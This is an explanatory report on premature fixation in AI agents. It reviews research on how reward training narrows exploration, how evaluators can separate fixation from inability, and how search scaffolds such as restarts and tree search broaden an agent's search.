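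### Training that rewards correct answers

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Since the attempts come from the model itself, an approach it already tends to use appears more often and so gets more reinforcement. A rarer approach that also works may gradually disappear.

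If this happens, training should raise pass@1 (success in a single attempt) but lower the chance of at least one success in many attempts. According to *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026), Yue and colleagues found this pattern in 2025. With enough attempts, the original models solved more problems than the trained ones.

Later results support the same conclusion, though some are weak evidence. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. Those percentages match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the decline could come from a single problem. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) measures the variety of attempts directly. After a common form of this training, a small Qwen2.5 model's attempts were less varied on all six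 math benchmarks by all three measures.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked the change while training a 7-billion-parameter math model for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems. The table shows the model's average results on two difficult benchmarks.

| Stage | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.5% | 79.7% |
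| After 5 passes | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 passes | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The last 15 passes added almost nothing to pass@1 and cost 4.6 points of pass@256. Chen and colleagues explain this with the formula for a problem that the model solves with probability p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves problem A in 1 of 8 attempts and problem B in 1 of 100. Its pass@256 is almost 100% on A and 92% on B. If training raises its success rate on A to 7 in 8, pass@256 on A can barely improve. If the same training lowers its success rate on B to 1 in 1,000, pass@256 on B falls to 23%. Average pass@1 rises from about 7% to 44%, even though the model now almost never solves B in a single attempt.

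But a model whose pass@256 fell may still have learned something new. Chen and colleagues found that some problems the original model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, although more went from solvable to unsolvable. Luck could explain some of these gains, since a model with a 0.5% chance per attempt fails all 256 about 28% of the time. A second experiment provides stronger evidence. When the researchers trained the model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts, its pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the original model's.

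They then designed a method that gives most weight to these unsolved problems. On all four benchmarks, the resulting model matched or beat the original at pass@256 and kept most of the gain in pass@1. Narrowing therefore depends on how developers train the model. The experiments used one set of training problems and models of about 7 billion parameters, so the effect could differ in frontier models.

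The math results also measure variety between separate attempts, whereas premature fixation happens within a run. The two could be related. If training makes a model favor the kind of approach that usually succeeds, the model will probably do better on tasks where that approach works. On a task where it can't make the approach work, it could use up its budget trying, in run after run.

The closest evidence on agents is mixed. Ye and colleagues found that rewarding agents for completing tasks reduced how much they explored their surroundings, while Schmied and colleagues found that rewards increased exploration in bandit games. The difference may come from what the rewards encouraged. In a 50-step bandit game, an agent that finds a better button early can collect higher rewards for the rest of the game. An agent rewarded only for finishing a task has no reason to keep exploring once it knows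 a method that works.

### Causes an evaluator could remove cheaply

An agent's wrong beliefs about its budget or scoring rule are the easiest cause to address, because two sentences can state both. The *EconEvals* results suggest that stating them may not change much, but it would rule out wrong beliefs as an explanation for a low score. In the Firefox test, for example, it is unclear whether Sonnet 4.6 knew how long it had.

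Starting new runs or replacing the record with a summary is also an easy way to limit the influence of an agent's history, but the agent may lose useful findings along with its old assumptions.

An evaluator can counter greediness by making the agent examine every candidate before it settles on one. In a game with 10 buttons, this takes 10 of the 50 steps. It would take far more work in the Firefox test, which had 50 crash categories, and the agent might not be able to tell from a brief look at a crash whether it could turn it into an exploit.

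Evaluators can easily allow more reasoning where the model supports it, though this uses more tokens. For example, they could repeat the Firefox test with extended thinking turned on. This might not work, since more reasoning did not reliably help in the search tasks with planted traps.

An outside evaluator can't undo the effects of training. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choices more random, is a poor substitute. In Little Alchemy 2, it led models to try more new combinations, most of which produced nothing.

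## How can an evaluator tell fixation from inability?

Fixation and inability can produce the same score, so an evaluator has to change the task or examine the runs to tell them apart. In the removal test, the evaluator changes the task by taking out the salient candidates and then runs the evaluation again.

### Why removing candidates shouldn't help

If an evaluator removes a candidate, an agent that chooses well should score the same, or lower if it had been succeeding with that candidate. The removal gives the agent no new options, and it could already ignore a candidate it was unable to develop. A higher score suggests that the agent had been wasting runs on the removed candidate.

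The two-step formula makes this precise. Let r be the share of runs that commit to the removed candidates, Dᵣ the success rate of those runs, and Dₒ the success rate of all other runs. Then

score before = r × Dᵣ + (1 − r) × Dₒ

score after = Dₒ

change = r × (Dₒ − Dᵣ)

This assumes that removal changes the agent's choices (the sᵢ) but not its chance of success with each remaining candidate (the dᵢ). It also assumes that the runs that went to the removed candidates are now spread over the others in the same proportions as before. Under these assumptions, the score rises only if the agent succeeded less often with the removed candidates than with the rest. In the nightly job example, the rise is 0.95 × (0.30 − 0), or 28.5 percentage points.

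The rise in score is generally a minimum estimate of the loss from fixation, because the agent may still not pick the best remaining option. An unchanged score is weak evidence against fixation, because with the noisy query gone, the agent might fixate on the second-noisiest query and fail with that one too.

As with Firefox 147, a score can also rise for reasons unrelated to selection, such as chance or a shorter list leaving more of the budget for development.

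A removed candidate may also have misled the agent about the others. Suppose the query's warnings appear in the log whenever a file transfer stalls. An agent working on the transfer may blame the query, so deleting the query makes the transfer easier to fix. The score rises even if the agent picks each remaining candidate as often as before.

### Assigning a candidate to each run

A more direct test assigns each run one candidate and forbids the others, which measures dᵢ. If the agent fixes the nightly job in 30% of the runs where it has to work on the file transfer, it has the skill, and its 1.5% score in free runs is a selection problem.

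Suggesting a starting point is weaker than assigning a candidate because the agent may move on to other candidates, as happened in the Firefox test. *From Finding to Fixing* (Shi, Yang and Chen, 2026) gave coding agents lists of suspicious code locations from six automated tools. The lists affected where agents looked first, but agents could often reach the relevant code even when every suggestion was wrong. An evaluator who wants to measure dᵢ therefore has to block access to the other candidates or discard runs in which the agent turns to them.

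Assignment can also show that development is the main obstacle. *Beyond Localization* (2026) gave code-repair systems the correct locations, but success rates stayed below 50%, and most of the remaining failures were patches that didn't work.

Even an agent that is told where a bug is may still have many choices to make. Shi and colleagues found that describing a bug's cause could improve repair beyond what giving its location alone achieved. An agent that knows the right file can still fixate on the wrong explanation of the bug, so a low success rate on an assigned file doesn't prove inability.

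Small samples can also make inability look like fixation. Suppose ten candidates each have a true success rate of 10%, and each gets five runs. There is a 57% chance that at least one candidate succeeds two or more times, for an observed rate of at least 40%. An evaluator who takes the best result as the attainable rate would then see fixation where there is none. Retesting the apparent winner with new runs avoids this.

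### Shuffling order and labels

Shuffling the options measures how much an option's position affects whether a model picks it. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) asked models to choose between two tools and ran every pair in both orders. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini picked the first tool about 86% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored the second tool in an earlier, exploratory experiment, so an evaluator can't assume that every model favors the first option.

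Wording mattered too. Adding four kinds of praise with no checkable information, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool", raised a tool's share of choices by about 43 percentage points. But order made no difference to GPT-5.4 nano when only one of the tools covered the region or language that the task needed. Presentation may therefore matter much less when the options clearly differ.

Evaluators should shuffle labels as well as positions, because *SCOPE* (2025) describes them as separate sources of bias in multiple-choice tests. Shuffling does not stop order from affecting an agent's choices. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), models played a game with several card decks and strongly preferred certain decks in the first round. Reshuffling the decks during the game reduced the effect of order but did not remove it. Evaluators should therefore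 record the order in each run and compare the agent's choices across orders.

If the agent keeps choosing the same candidate wherever it appears and whatever its label, the agent prefers it for its content. This seems true of the two Firefox bugs, which the runs still found when Anthropic varied the starting category. An evaluator can't tell from shuffling the candidates whether that preference is a mistake.

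### Logging what the agent tried

A log can help show whether an agent stayed with a candidate too long. It should list the candidates the agent examined, its attempts on each, what each attempt revealed, and when the agent moved on.

*Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) gives a rubric for labeling an agent's attempts. A step is exploratory if it tests or rules out a plausible option and adds to what the agent knows, so a reasonable first attempt can be exploratory even if it fails. Retrying an option the agent has already ruled out, without meaningful changes, counts as noise.

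Simpler logs provide less precise evidence. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares the files that coding agents edited with the files that developers changed to fix the same bugs. An agent passes if its edits include every file the developers changed. Codex passed on 75% of the bugs, Claude Code on 66%, Gemini CLI on 49% and Qwen Code on 40%. However, an agent could pass by editing far too many files, or fail despite fixing the bug in another way. Shi and colleagues also found that successful repairs were not always in the places a single reference patch would suggest. The final edits also don't show which other files the agent considered or when it rejected them.

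Logs should cover actions as well as stated reasoning, because the two can diverge. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents in simple grid worlds about their situation and examined their internal activations. The agents often had better information about the state of the world and the value of their options than their behavior reflected. An agent that keeps working on a failing candidate may therefore already have the information it needs to stop. Mehta and Datta's hidden-state detector can't replace a log, because it measures only stability.

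### How many runs does a removal test need?

In a milder version of the nightly job, the agent can never speed up the query but would succeed 12% of the time with any other part. The evaluator compares two arms, one with the full list and one without the query. The agent picks the query in 58% of runs with the full list, so it scores 5% in that arm, compared with 12% in the other.

An online calculator from Select Statistics uses this formula for the number of runs in each arm:

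n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a rise from 5% to 12%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.1056) / 0.0049 ≈ 245

A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer*, a guide to sample sizes for medical researchers, gives 248. The evaluator needs about 250 runs per arm, or 500 in total, and would still miss a real effect one time in five. Detecting a rise from 5% to 8% would take about 1,055 runs per arm.

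These numbers are for independent runs. If the runs come in groups of five, as in the Firefox test, a correlation of 0.2 within groups raises the number of runs needed from 245 to about 440.

Two arms can show that the score rose, but not why. The table shows the results further arms would give under four explanations, all starting from a score of 5% on the full list. In the assigned arms, the job keeps all ten parts, but the agent is allowed to work on only one.

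| Explanation | Query removed | Other material of equal length removed | Assigned to the query | Assigned to another part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixation on the query | 12% | about 5% | 0% | 12% |
| Inability | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Less to read | 12% | 12% | about 12% | about 12% |
| Query misleads the agent about other parts | 12% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The five arms take 1,250 runs at 250 runs each. An evaluator can check with less effort by reading the logs from the original arm. If this kind of fixation is the cause, about 58% of those runs should have ended on the query.

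### Measuring errors from actions alone

In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) also try to separate the two kinds of failure, using only the agent's moves and no extra experimental arms.

In their test, an agent crosses a grid one cell at a time and sees only which neighboring cells it can enter. Some cells contain tasks with random names such as 9J7T, and the agent may have to complete certain tasks before others. It must find and complete a goal task within a budget of three moves per open cell. The researchers score each move as follows:

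1. They list the useful destinations. These are the unvisited cells that the agent knows it can reach and the tasks that it has found and could now complete. Once the goal task is ready, it is the only useful destination.
2. They check whether the move reached a useful destination or brought the agent closer to at least one. If not, the move is an error.
3. If there are several destinations, they also check for repetition, because an agent can wander back and forth while always getting closer to something.
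4. They count an exploration error if only unvisited cells were useful, an exploitation error if only ready tasks were useful, and one of each if both were.
5. They divide each count by the number of moves at which that kind of action was appropriate.

The repetition check uses a "stale score" for the moves since the agent last entered a new cell or completed a task:

S = c + e + n

Here c is the number of separate loops in the agent's path, e counts every crossing between the same two cells after the second, and n counts every visit to the same cell after the second. A move that raises S is an error. For example, if an agent in an already explored corridor steps up, back, down and back again, the fourth move brings it to the middle cell for the third time, so S rises to 1. Going into a dead end and returning once does not raise S.

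Across 13 models, differences in exploration error (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for about 95% of the variation in success rates, and exploitation error for less than 1%. This is partly due to the design, since an agent can't complete a task it hasn't found. Failure may also raise the error rate, because a lost agent keeps wandering until its budget runs out, while a successful one stops.

The two errors partly overlap. Telling GPT-4.1 to prioritize exploration lowered its exploration error from 0.123 to 0.099, but also lowered its exploitation error from 0.143 to 0.130. Telling it to prioritize exploitation lowered its exploitation error by almost the same amount, to 0.129. Some overlap is unavoidable because a bad move counts as both errors when both kinds of destination are available.

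The measure's main weakness for detecting premature fixation is that it doesn't penalize greedy choices. When a ready task and unvisited cells are both available, an agent can always go to the task without making an error. Park and colleagues allow this deliberately to avoid favoring one strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, but Opus 4.6 tended to head straight for known targets while Gemini kept visiting new cells on the way. The measure is therefore better at detecting aimless repetition than early commitment. It also hardly tests development, since completing a ready task only requires walking to it.

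### Dividing up the missing reward

Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, ask how well a perfect player could do with the information the agent has gathered. Let R be the agent's reward, R* the highest possible reward, and R′ the reward of a perfect player who knows only what the agent has seen. Then

exploration gap = R* − R′

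exploitation gap = R′ − R

The two gaps add up to the total missing reward. In one of the paper's examples, an agent earns 9 out of a possible 15 and has seen nothing better, so all 6 missing points are an exploration gap. In the next round, it tries a new route and earns only 3, but learns enough for a perfect player to earn 12. Its missing reward doubles to 12 even though its exploration gap shrinks to 3, because it now has an exploitation gap of 9.

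The researchers tested 11 models in mazes and in grids of rooms containing balls worth 1 to 10 points. The agent could collect up to three balls per round, kept a record of earlier rounds, and was told to explore. A program calculated the best route using only the balls and rooms the agent had seen. The table shows selected results from the last round in the grids, as shares of the highest possible reward.

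| Player | Missing reward | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| o1-mini | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Random moves | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini missed similar amounts of reward for opposite reasons. Sonnet collected most of what it had found but failed to find better balls, while o1-mini found nearly everything but collected much less than it could have. That isn't necessarily a fault in o1-mini, because the instructions were to explore, and exploring reduces the reward collected. Both models are from 2024, and newer ones may do much better.

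This method requires a perfect player, which is impossible to compute for many tasks. When Grams and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B in its place, the results were unreliable.

Comparing an agent with a perfect player can also hide fixation. Suppose Sonnet 4.6 examined every Firefox crash, spent its whole run on the two best bugs and failed. A perfect player with the same information could have built an exploit from those bugs, so the exploration gap would be zero. The whole loss would count as poor exploitation, even if Sonnet 4.6 could have succeeded with another bug.

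To find fixation, the evaluator should compare the agent with its own best result on an assigned candidate:

1 − Σ sᵢdᵢ = (1 − max dᵢ) + (max dᵢ − Σ sᵢdᵢ)

The first term on the right is the shortfall in development, and the second is the loss from selection. In the original nightly job, the agent fails 98.5% of the time. Development accounts for 70 percentage points of that failure rate, and selection accounts for the other 28.5.

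### Tasks with no list of candidates

All of these methods are harder to use when the candidates are ideas rather than items on a list. A research task, for example, may have no file to delete and nothing to shuffle. It also has no map of all the possible approaches, which both published measures require.

An evaluator can still approximate the removal test by running the agent several times, grouping its approaches, and then running it again with an instruction not to use the most common one. This is weaker than deleting a candidate, because the agent may still use the forbidden approach under another name. The grouping also requires judgement, because counting every small change as a new approach would repeat the problem with the exploration rate in *EconEvals*.

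An evaluator can assign only approaches that someone has thought of, so the best result is a lower limit on what the agent could achieve. Models can help extend the list. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation in separate tasks and found that models were useful for suggesting options when there were many possibilities with meaningful descriptions.

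The source of the suggestions affects what the evaluator can conclude. If the agent lists an approach itself, succeeds when told to use it, and neglects it in free runs, the problem is in how it chooses approaches. If it succeeds only with approaches suggested by a person or a stronger model, it may have lacked good ideas, as DeepSeek V3.1 did in the protein experiment.

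## Which instructions and search scaffolds make agents search more widely?

Telling an agent to keep working makes it use more of its budget (persistence), but doesn't necessarily make it try more candidates (breadth). In the nightly job example, a fixated agent told to keep working would just rewrite the noisy query more times.

Fresh runs, assigned candidates and branching scaffolds can all broaden a search. Their effect on results depends on how much the new attempts differ from the old ones and whether the scaffold can identify promising attempts. In two controlled comparisons, simple scaffolds that always built on their best attempt performed about as well as far more elaborate ones.

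### Getting agents to use their budget

In an experiment from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had to learn a hidden judge's taste in poems. The agent wrote prompts for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which used them to write poems. The agent could ask the judge to score these poems, up to a fixed number of scores. The agent was evaluated on how much the judge liked the poems from its final prompt.

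With a larger budget, the agent asked for more scores but used a smaller share of those available. The researchers tried four changes to the scaffold to keep it going:

- **Work-harder loop:** Whenever the agent submitted a prompt, the scaffold saved it and told the agent to keep improving.
- **Submission gate:** The scaffold told the agent that the final evaluation would unlock only after it had spent 95% of its budget.
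- **Handoff:** When the agent submitted, the scaffold replaced it with a fresh agent, which received the saved prompt, a summary and all the earlier results.
- **Frequent compaction:** The scaffold condensed the agent's record every 40,000 tokens.

The work-harder loop soon stopped having any effect. With a budget of 10,000 scores, the agent said in 13 of 15 runs that it had run out of ideas or could not improve further. It kept replying to the scaffold but stopped asking for scores, on average with more than half its budget left. The submission gate made agents use nearly all of their budget, but much of it went to rescoring their existing prompts in large batches. Handoff and compaction gave the best results.

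The researchers also added two notes to the agent's instructions. In the first, they told the agent that the task was learnable and that near-perfect scores were possible. In the second, they told it to keep looking for "qualitatively different hypotheses". The first note alone tripled GPT-5.5's result with a budget of 1,000 scores, from 0.133 to 0.412 on a normalized scale. Combining both notes with handoffs roughly doubled Opus 4.6's result at every budget.

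Persistence doesn't explain all of this improvement. With a budget of 1,000 scores, the agents already used most of them, yet resetting their context still helped. It also made them use about 2.4 times as many tokens, so they were thinking more about each score. The researchers didn't count how many different hypotheses the agents tried, so the improvement could have come from a broader search or from more careful analysis of the same ideas.

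The methods that worked also have limits. The encouraging note was true for this task, but evaluators often don't know whether a task is solvable, and the note would only waste budget on an impossible one. A handoff can pass on a fixation if the summary names the noisy query as the cause. The agents also had a judge that scored every attempt, which many real tasks lack. Some other methods failed even on this task, including a long instruction to try hard and a manager agent that divided the budget among other agents.

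### Persistence on an assigned bug

On ExploitBench, where the tester assigns the bug, encouragement helped much less. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 up to 300 turns per attempt. In one arm, the model worked until it chose to stop, and in the other, the scaffold prompted it to keep trying if it stopped early without a full exploit. The prompting raised the average number of milestones reached from 3.96 to 4.18 out of 16, and the model never completed an exploit in either arm.

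An earlier round of the same benchmark gave a similar result for a much stronger model. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the scaffold encouraged models that stopped early and warned those close to the limit to wrap up. The technology news site The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview's average rose from 9.55 to 9.90 with these prompts, and that GPT-5.5 scored 4.30 without them and 5.51 with them. However, GPT-5.5's lower score comes from OpenAI's Codex scaffold, which may account for part of the difference.

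These averages may understate the keep-trying prompt's effect on attempts where the agent tried to stop early. The prompt does nothing in an attempt that already uses all 300 turns, and Anthropic does not report how often the scaffold sent it. If Sonnet 5 tried to stop early in a fifth of its attempts, the overall average gain of 0.22 milestones would mean an average gain of 1.1 in those attempts.

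ExploitBench tests only persistence, because each task specifies one bug and a model can't improve its score by moving to an easier one. In the Firefox test, the same prompt might give an agent time to reach another bug, or it might keep the agent on the one it couldn't exploit.

### Starting again

The simplest way to broaden a search is to run the agent several times from the beginning. In the nightly job, the success rate p is 1.5%, so ten independent restarts have only a 14% chance of at least one success, by the pass@k formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. On average, the agent pursues the query in 9.5 of those ten runs.

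Suppose the scaffold instead assigns one run to each candidate. The chance of at least one success is now

1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − d₁₀) = 1 − 1 × 0.7⁹ = 96%

where dᵢ is the agent's chance of success with candidate i. The model, the number of runs and the budget per run are all the same. To reach 96% by restarting, the agent would need about 213 runs.

Restarts help even less if the agent has the same fixation in every run. Suppose the agent always picks the hopeless query on 95% of jobs like this one and never picks it on the other 5%. The average success rate is still 1.5%, but ten restarts now solve only 4.9% of the jobs, and no number of restarts can solve more than 5%.

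An average score can therefore overstate the value of repetition. Pass@k rises more and more slowly as the success rate p increases, so applying the formula to the average p gives a higher result than averaging pass@k over tasks with different success rates. An evaluator should calculate pass@k for each task and then take the average.

Assigning candidates lowers the chance of success when the agent's preference is sound. In the earlier example of sensible focus, where the salient candidate works 60% of the time and the others 30%, three ordinary restarts succeed 93% of the time, while three runs on different candidates chosen at random succeed 70% of the time. With enough runs to cover all ten candidates, both methods succeed more than 98% of the time.

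Both methods use compute in proportion to the number of full runs, although the runs can happen in parallel. Splitting a single budget into shorter runs avoids the extra compute and often helped in the search tasks with planted traps. Both methods also need a way to recognize success. An engineer can check whether the nightly job finished by six, but a researcher with ten competing explanations of an experiment may not know which one is right.

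### How a tree search divides its budget

Restarts throw away whatever the agent learned in its earlier runs. A tree search keeps the results and uses them to decide which attempt to build on next. Each attempt becomes a point in a tree, and each revision of that attempt becomes a new point below it. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, use a version with four steps:

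1. **Select:** The scaffold starts at the top of the tree and follows the most promising branch until it reaches an attempt that nobody has revised yet.
2. **Propose:** It asks the model for one or more revisions of that attempt.
3. **Score:** It runs each revision and measures the result.
4. **Back up:** It adds the new score to the average of every earlier attempt on the same branch.

To select a branch, the scaffold uses a formula much like the upper-confidence-bound rule:

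value = Q + c√(ln N / n)

Here Q is the average score on the branch, n is the number of attempts on it, N is the total number of attempts on all branches at that level, and c sets how strongly the search explores.

In one version of the nightly job, rewriting the query saves a little time but never enough. A change's score is the share of the required time saving it achieves. The model first proposes one change to the query, one to a file transfer and one to an index, which score 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. The table shows the value of each branch when c = 0.25.

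| Latest result | Query | File transfer | Index | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three attempts | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.31 | Query |
| Revised query scores 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.34 | File transfer |
| Revised transfer scores 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.37 | File transfer |

The weak second attempt lowers the query's average from 0.20 to 0.15, so the search moves to the file transfer. A greedy scaffold, which always revises the best single attempt, would return to the query because the first rewrite's 0.20 would still be the highest score. It could keep revising the query until the budget ran out.

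This example needs a score that rewards partial progress. If the score recorded only whether the job had finished by six, every failed attempt would get 0, and the uncertainty bonus would spread attempts evenly over the three branches. That would still prevent fixation, but the scores would not show which branch to develop.

Rewarding partial progress can also misdirect a search. In the Firefox test, a search that gave half a point for partial control could keep returning to bugs that almost never lead to a full exploit.

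Every attempt in the tree also takes time to score. If the nightly job runs for five hours, the five attempts in the example take 25 hours unless the engineer can test them on a smaller copy.

### Search method and proposals on MLE-bench

Toledo and colleagues tested this approach on 22 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark of past Kaggle machine-learning competitions. Agents had 24 hours and one GPU per task to build a model. The researchers measured how often the model would have earned a medal.

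The study separated the search method, which decides which attempt to revise, from the operators, which are the instructions for drafting, debugging and improving solutions. Replacing the greedy search in AIDE, an existing agent, with tree search or an evolutionary method hardly changed the medal rate when the operators stayed the same. Tree search gave nearly the same results whether c, the weight on its exploration bonus, was 0 (no bonus), 0.25 or 0.75.

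New operators helped more than tree search did. With DeepSeek-R1 and greedy search, the new operators raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%. Switching to tree search then raised it to about 47%. With OpenAI's o3, tree search and greedy search earned medals about equally often, although tree search won slightly more golds.

One of the new operators limited which earlier work the model saw. When drafting or improving a solution, the model saw only other revisions of the same starting point, which was meant to encourage different ideas. When debugging, it saw the full history of earlier fixes so that it wouldn't undo and redo the same change. The other changes prompted the model to try simple solutions before more advanced ones and to reason more. Because the researchers introduced these changes together, it is unclear how much the variety of ideas contributed. The new operators also roughly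 doubled the number of tokens the model wrote, although the time limit stayed the same.

These results would make sense if the model proposed similar changes wherever it was in the tree. A search method can distribute effort only among the candidates the model has proposed, so moving to another branch would achieve little.

A stronger model made a bigger difference than a better search method. *MARS* (2026) reports results for its scaffold with two of Google's models on the same 22 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned medals in 40.9% of runs, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview in 56.1%.

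### When the score misleads the search

The MLE-bench agents could not see the test data that determined their medals. They measured their progress on validation data, which they set aside from the training data. AIDE's validation results kept improving over the 24 hours, while its medal rate levelled off and fell slightly.

To measure how much poor final selection lowered scores, Toledo and colleagues let each agent search as usual but picked its final submission using the hidden test scores. Medal rates rose by 9 to 12 percentage points, more than the combined gain from the new operators and tree search. The agents had often found a better solution than the one they submitted.

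Choosing the final submission correctly removed the whole disadvantage of searching with validation scores for the tree-search and evolutionary agents, but only a little over 60% of it for the greedy agents. A greedy agent always revises its current highest-scoring solution, so a misleadingly high validation score can misdirect the rest of its search. This result supports broad search more strongly than the medal rates alone do.

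Submitting the three solutions with the best validation scores, instead of one, raised medal rates by about 10 points. This is easy to do when the task allows several submissions, but it also changes what is being measured, because an agent with three chances should do better than one with a single chance. An evaluator who does this for one model needs to do it for every model compared. *AIRA_2* (2026), a later research agent, tries to address the scoring problem directly with a component called Hidden Consistent Evaluation.

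### New attempts or revisions?

A standard tree search makes a fixed number of revisions each time it extends a branch. *Wider or Deeper?* (Misaki, Inoue and colleagues at Sakana AI, 2025) instead uses adaptive branching, in which the scaffold chooses at each step whether to generate a new answer or continue with an existing one.

The scaffold keeps an estimate of the likely scores from each choice. It draws one random score from each estimate and picks the choice with the higher score. A choice with few results so far has a wide range of plausible scores, so the scaffold sometimes picks it even when its average is lower.

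One version represents each estimate with a Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1. After scores r₁, r₂, and so on, its two parameters are

α = 0.5 + Σ rᵢ and β = 0.5 + Σ (1 − rᵢ)

and its average is α / (α + β). Suppose the first rewrite of the noisy query scores 0.2, and three revisions score 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The estimate for a new answer has an average of 0.7 / 2 = 0.35, while the estimate for further revision has an average of 0.9 / 4 = 0.23. The scaffold will therefore usually ask for something new. If the revisions had scored 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, it would usually have continued.

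Misaki and colleagues compared adaptive branching with standard tree search and with repeated sampling, which asks for a new answer every time. On programming contest problems, they allowed GPT-4o up to 128 calls per problem and DeepSeek-V3 up to 512. At these limits, adaptive branching solved the most problems with both models. With DeepSeek-V3, however, all the methods performed similarly up to about 64 calls, so adaptive branching may need a large number of calls to outperform the others.

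The researchers also tried two versions of it on three MLE-bench competitions. Both beat repeated sampling in two of them, but one finished slightly behind in the third.

The comparison gave each method the same number of calls, but a request for a revision uses more tokens than a request for a new answer because it includes the earlier answers and feedback. Repeated sampling might have done better with an equal token budget. The scaffold also needs a score for every answer. In the programming contests, it used public test cases for these scores, and the researchers used hidden ones for the final result. Misaki and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable score can be hard to develop for other tasks.

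### Letting the model decide when to switch

Tree search can fail if its exploration constant, c, is set badly. Herr, Rocktäschel and Raileanu (2025), in *LLM-First Search*, tested a method without this constant. At each step, the scaffold asks the model whether to continue on the current path or explore another. If the model continues, it rates the possible moves, and the scaffold takes the best and saves the others in a ranked list. If the model explores, the scaffold takes the highest-rated move from that list.

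The researchers used Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, and Sudoku, in which the player fills a grid without repeating a number in any row, column or block. The table shows the share of runs that solved the harder, seven-number Countdown puzzles and two sizes of Sudoku. Best-first search always continues from the position that the model rates highest.

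| Method | Countdown, GPT-4o | Countdown, o3-mini | 4×4 Sudoku, GPT-4o | 4×4 Sudoku, o3-mini | 6×6 Sudoku, o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-first search | 11% | 13% | 41% | 61% | 0% |
| Tree search, c = 0.5 | 33% | 41% | 100% | 91% | 4% |
| Tree search, c = 1.0 | 33% | not tested | 2% | not tested | not tested |
| Tree search, c = 2.5 | 24% | not tested | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| LLM-First Search | 47% | 79% | 97% | 97% | 25% |

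Raising c from 0.5 to 1.0 made no difference on Countdown but lowered GPT-4o's success on the small Sudoku from 100% to 2%. Sudoku requires a long series of correct moves, so the search probably spread its budget over many half-finished grids. This is the clearest case here of more exploration hurting performance. An evaluator who tuned c on one task and reused it on another could make a capable model appear almost unable to do the second.

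LLM-First Search did best in every column of the table except GPT-4o's small Sudoku, and its lead was larger with the stronger model. It also solved more puzzles per token. However, Herr and colleagues chose c = 0.5 using GPT-4o's results and did not test other values with o3-mini, so a better setting might have narrowed the lead with o3-mini.

The method asks the agent at each step whether to switch and then carries out its answer, which may help with the gap between knowing and doing that appeared in the broken-tool experiment. But unlike tree search, which depends on a measured score, this method depends on the model's judgment, so an agent that wrongly believes the next rewrite of the query will work would still choose to continue.

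Puzzles are also an easy case, because the program lists every legal move and can check the solution. An agent debugging software has to think of its own candidates, and its ranked list of alternatives might contain only other ways to rewrite the query.

### Six research agents with equal steps

The most recent of these comparisons, *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), gives little support to broad search as a general remedy. It tested six research agents on 18 tasks that involved improving an existing machine-learning method. All six used GPT-5.4, the same code editor and 100 experiments per run, and each ran three times on each task.

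The table shows the average improvement, where 0 means no improvement and 1 is the difference between the worst and best possible results. It also shows roughly how many distinct groups of solutions each agent tried per run, calculated from the published averages. The researchers grouped the solutions automatically by comparing the structure of their code.

| Agent | Search method | Improvement | Groups of solutions | Tokens per run |
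|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages | 0.193 | 3.5 | 1.4 million |
| Autoresearch | Greedy | 0.192 | 2.8 | 1.7 million |
| AIDE | Improves the best attempt, repairs failed ones | 0.178 | 3.2 | 1.7 million |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary | 0.151 | 6.6 | 0.9 million |
| AI Scientist v1 | Lists ideas, then develops each separately | 0.132 | 4.9 | 2.3 million |
| AIRA | Tree search | 0.132 | 3.2 | 1.1 million |

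Autoresearch, which keeps a change only if it improves the result, almost matched the best tree search. AIRA tied for last, although it comes from the same research in which tree search had done best on MLE-bench. Zou and colleagues had replaced each agent's editor and removed some other components to make the comparison fair, which may have hurt some agents more than others. Either way, a search method that does best on one benchmark may not do best on another.

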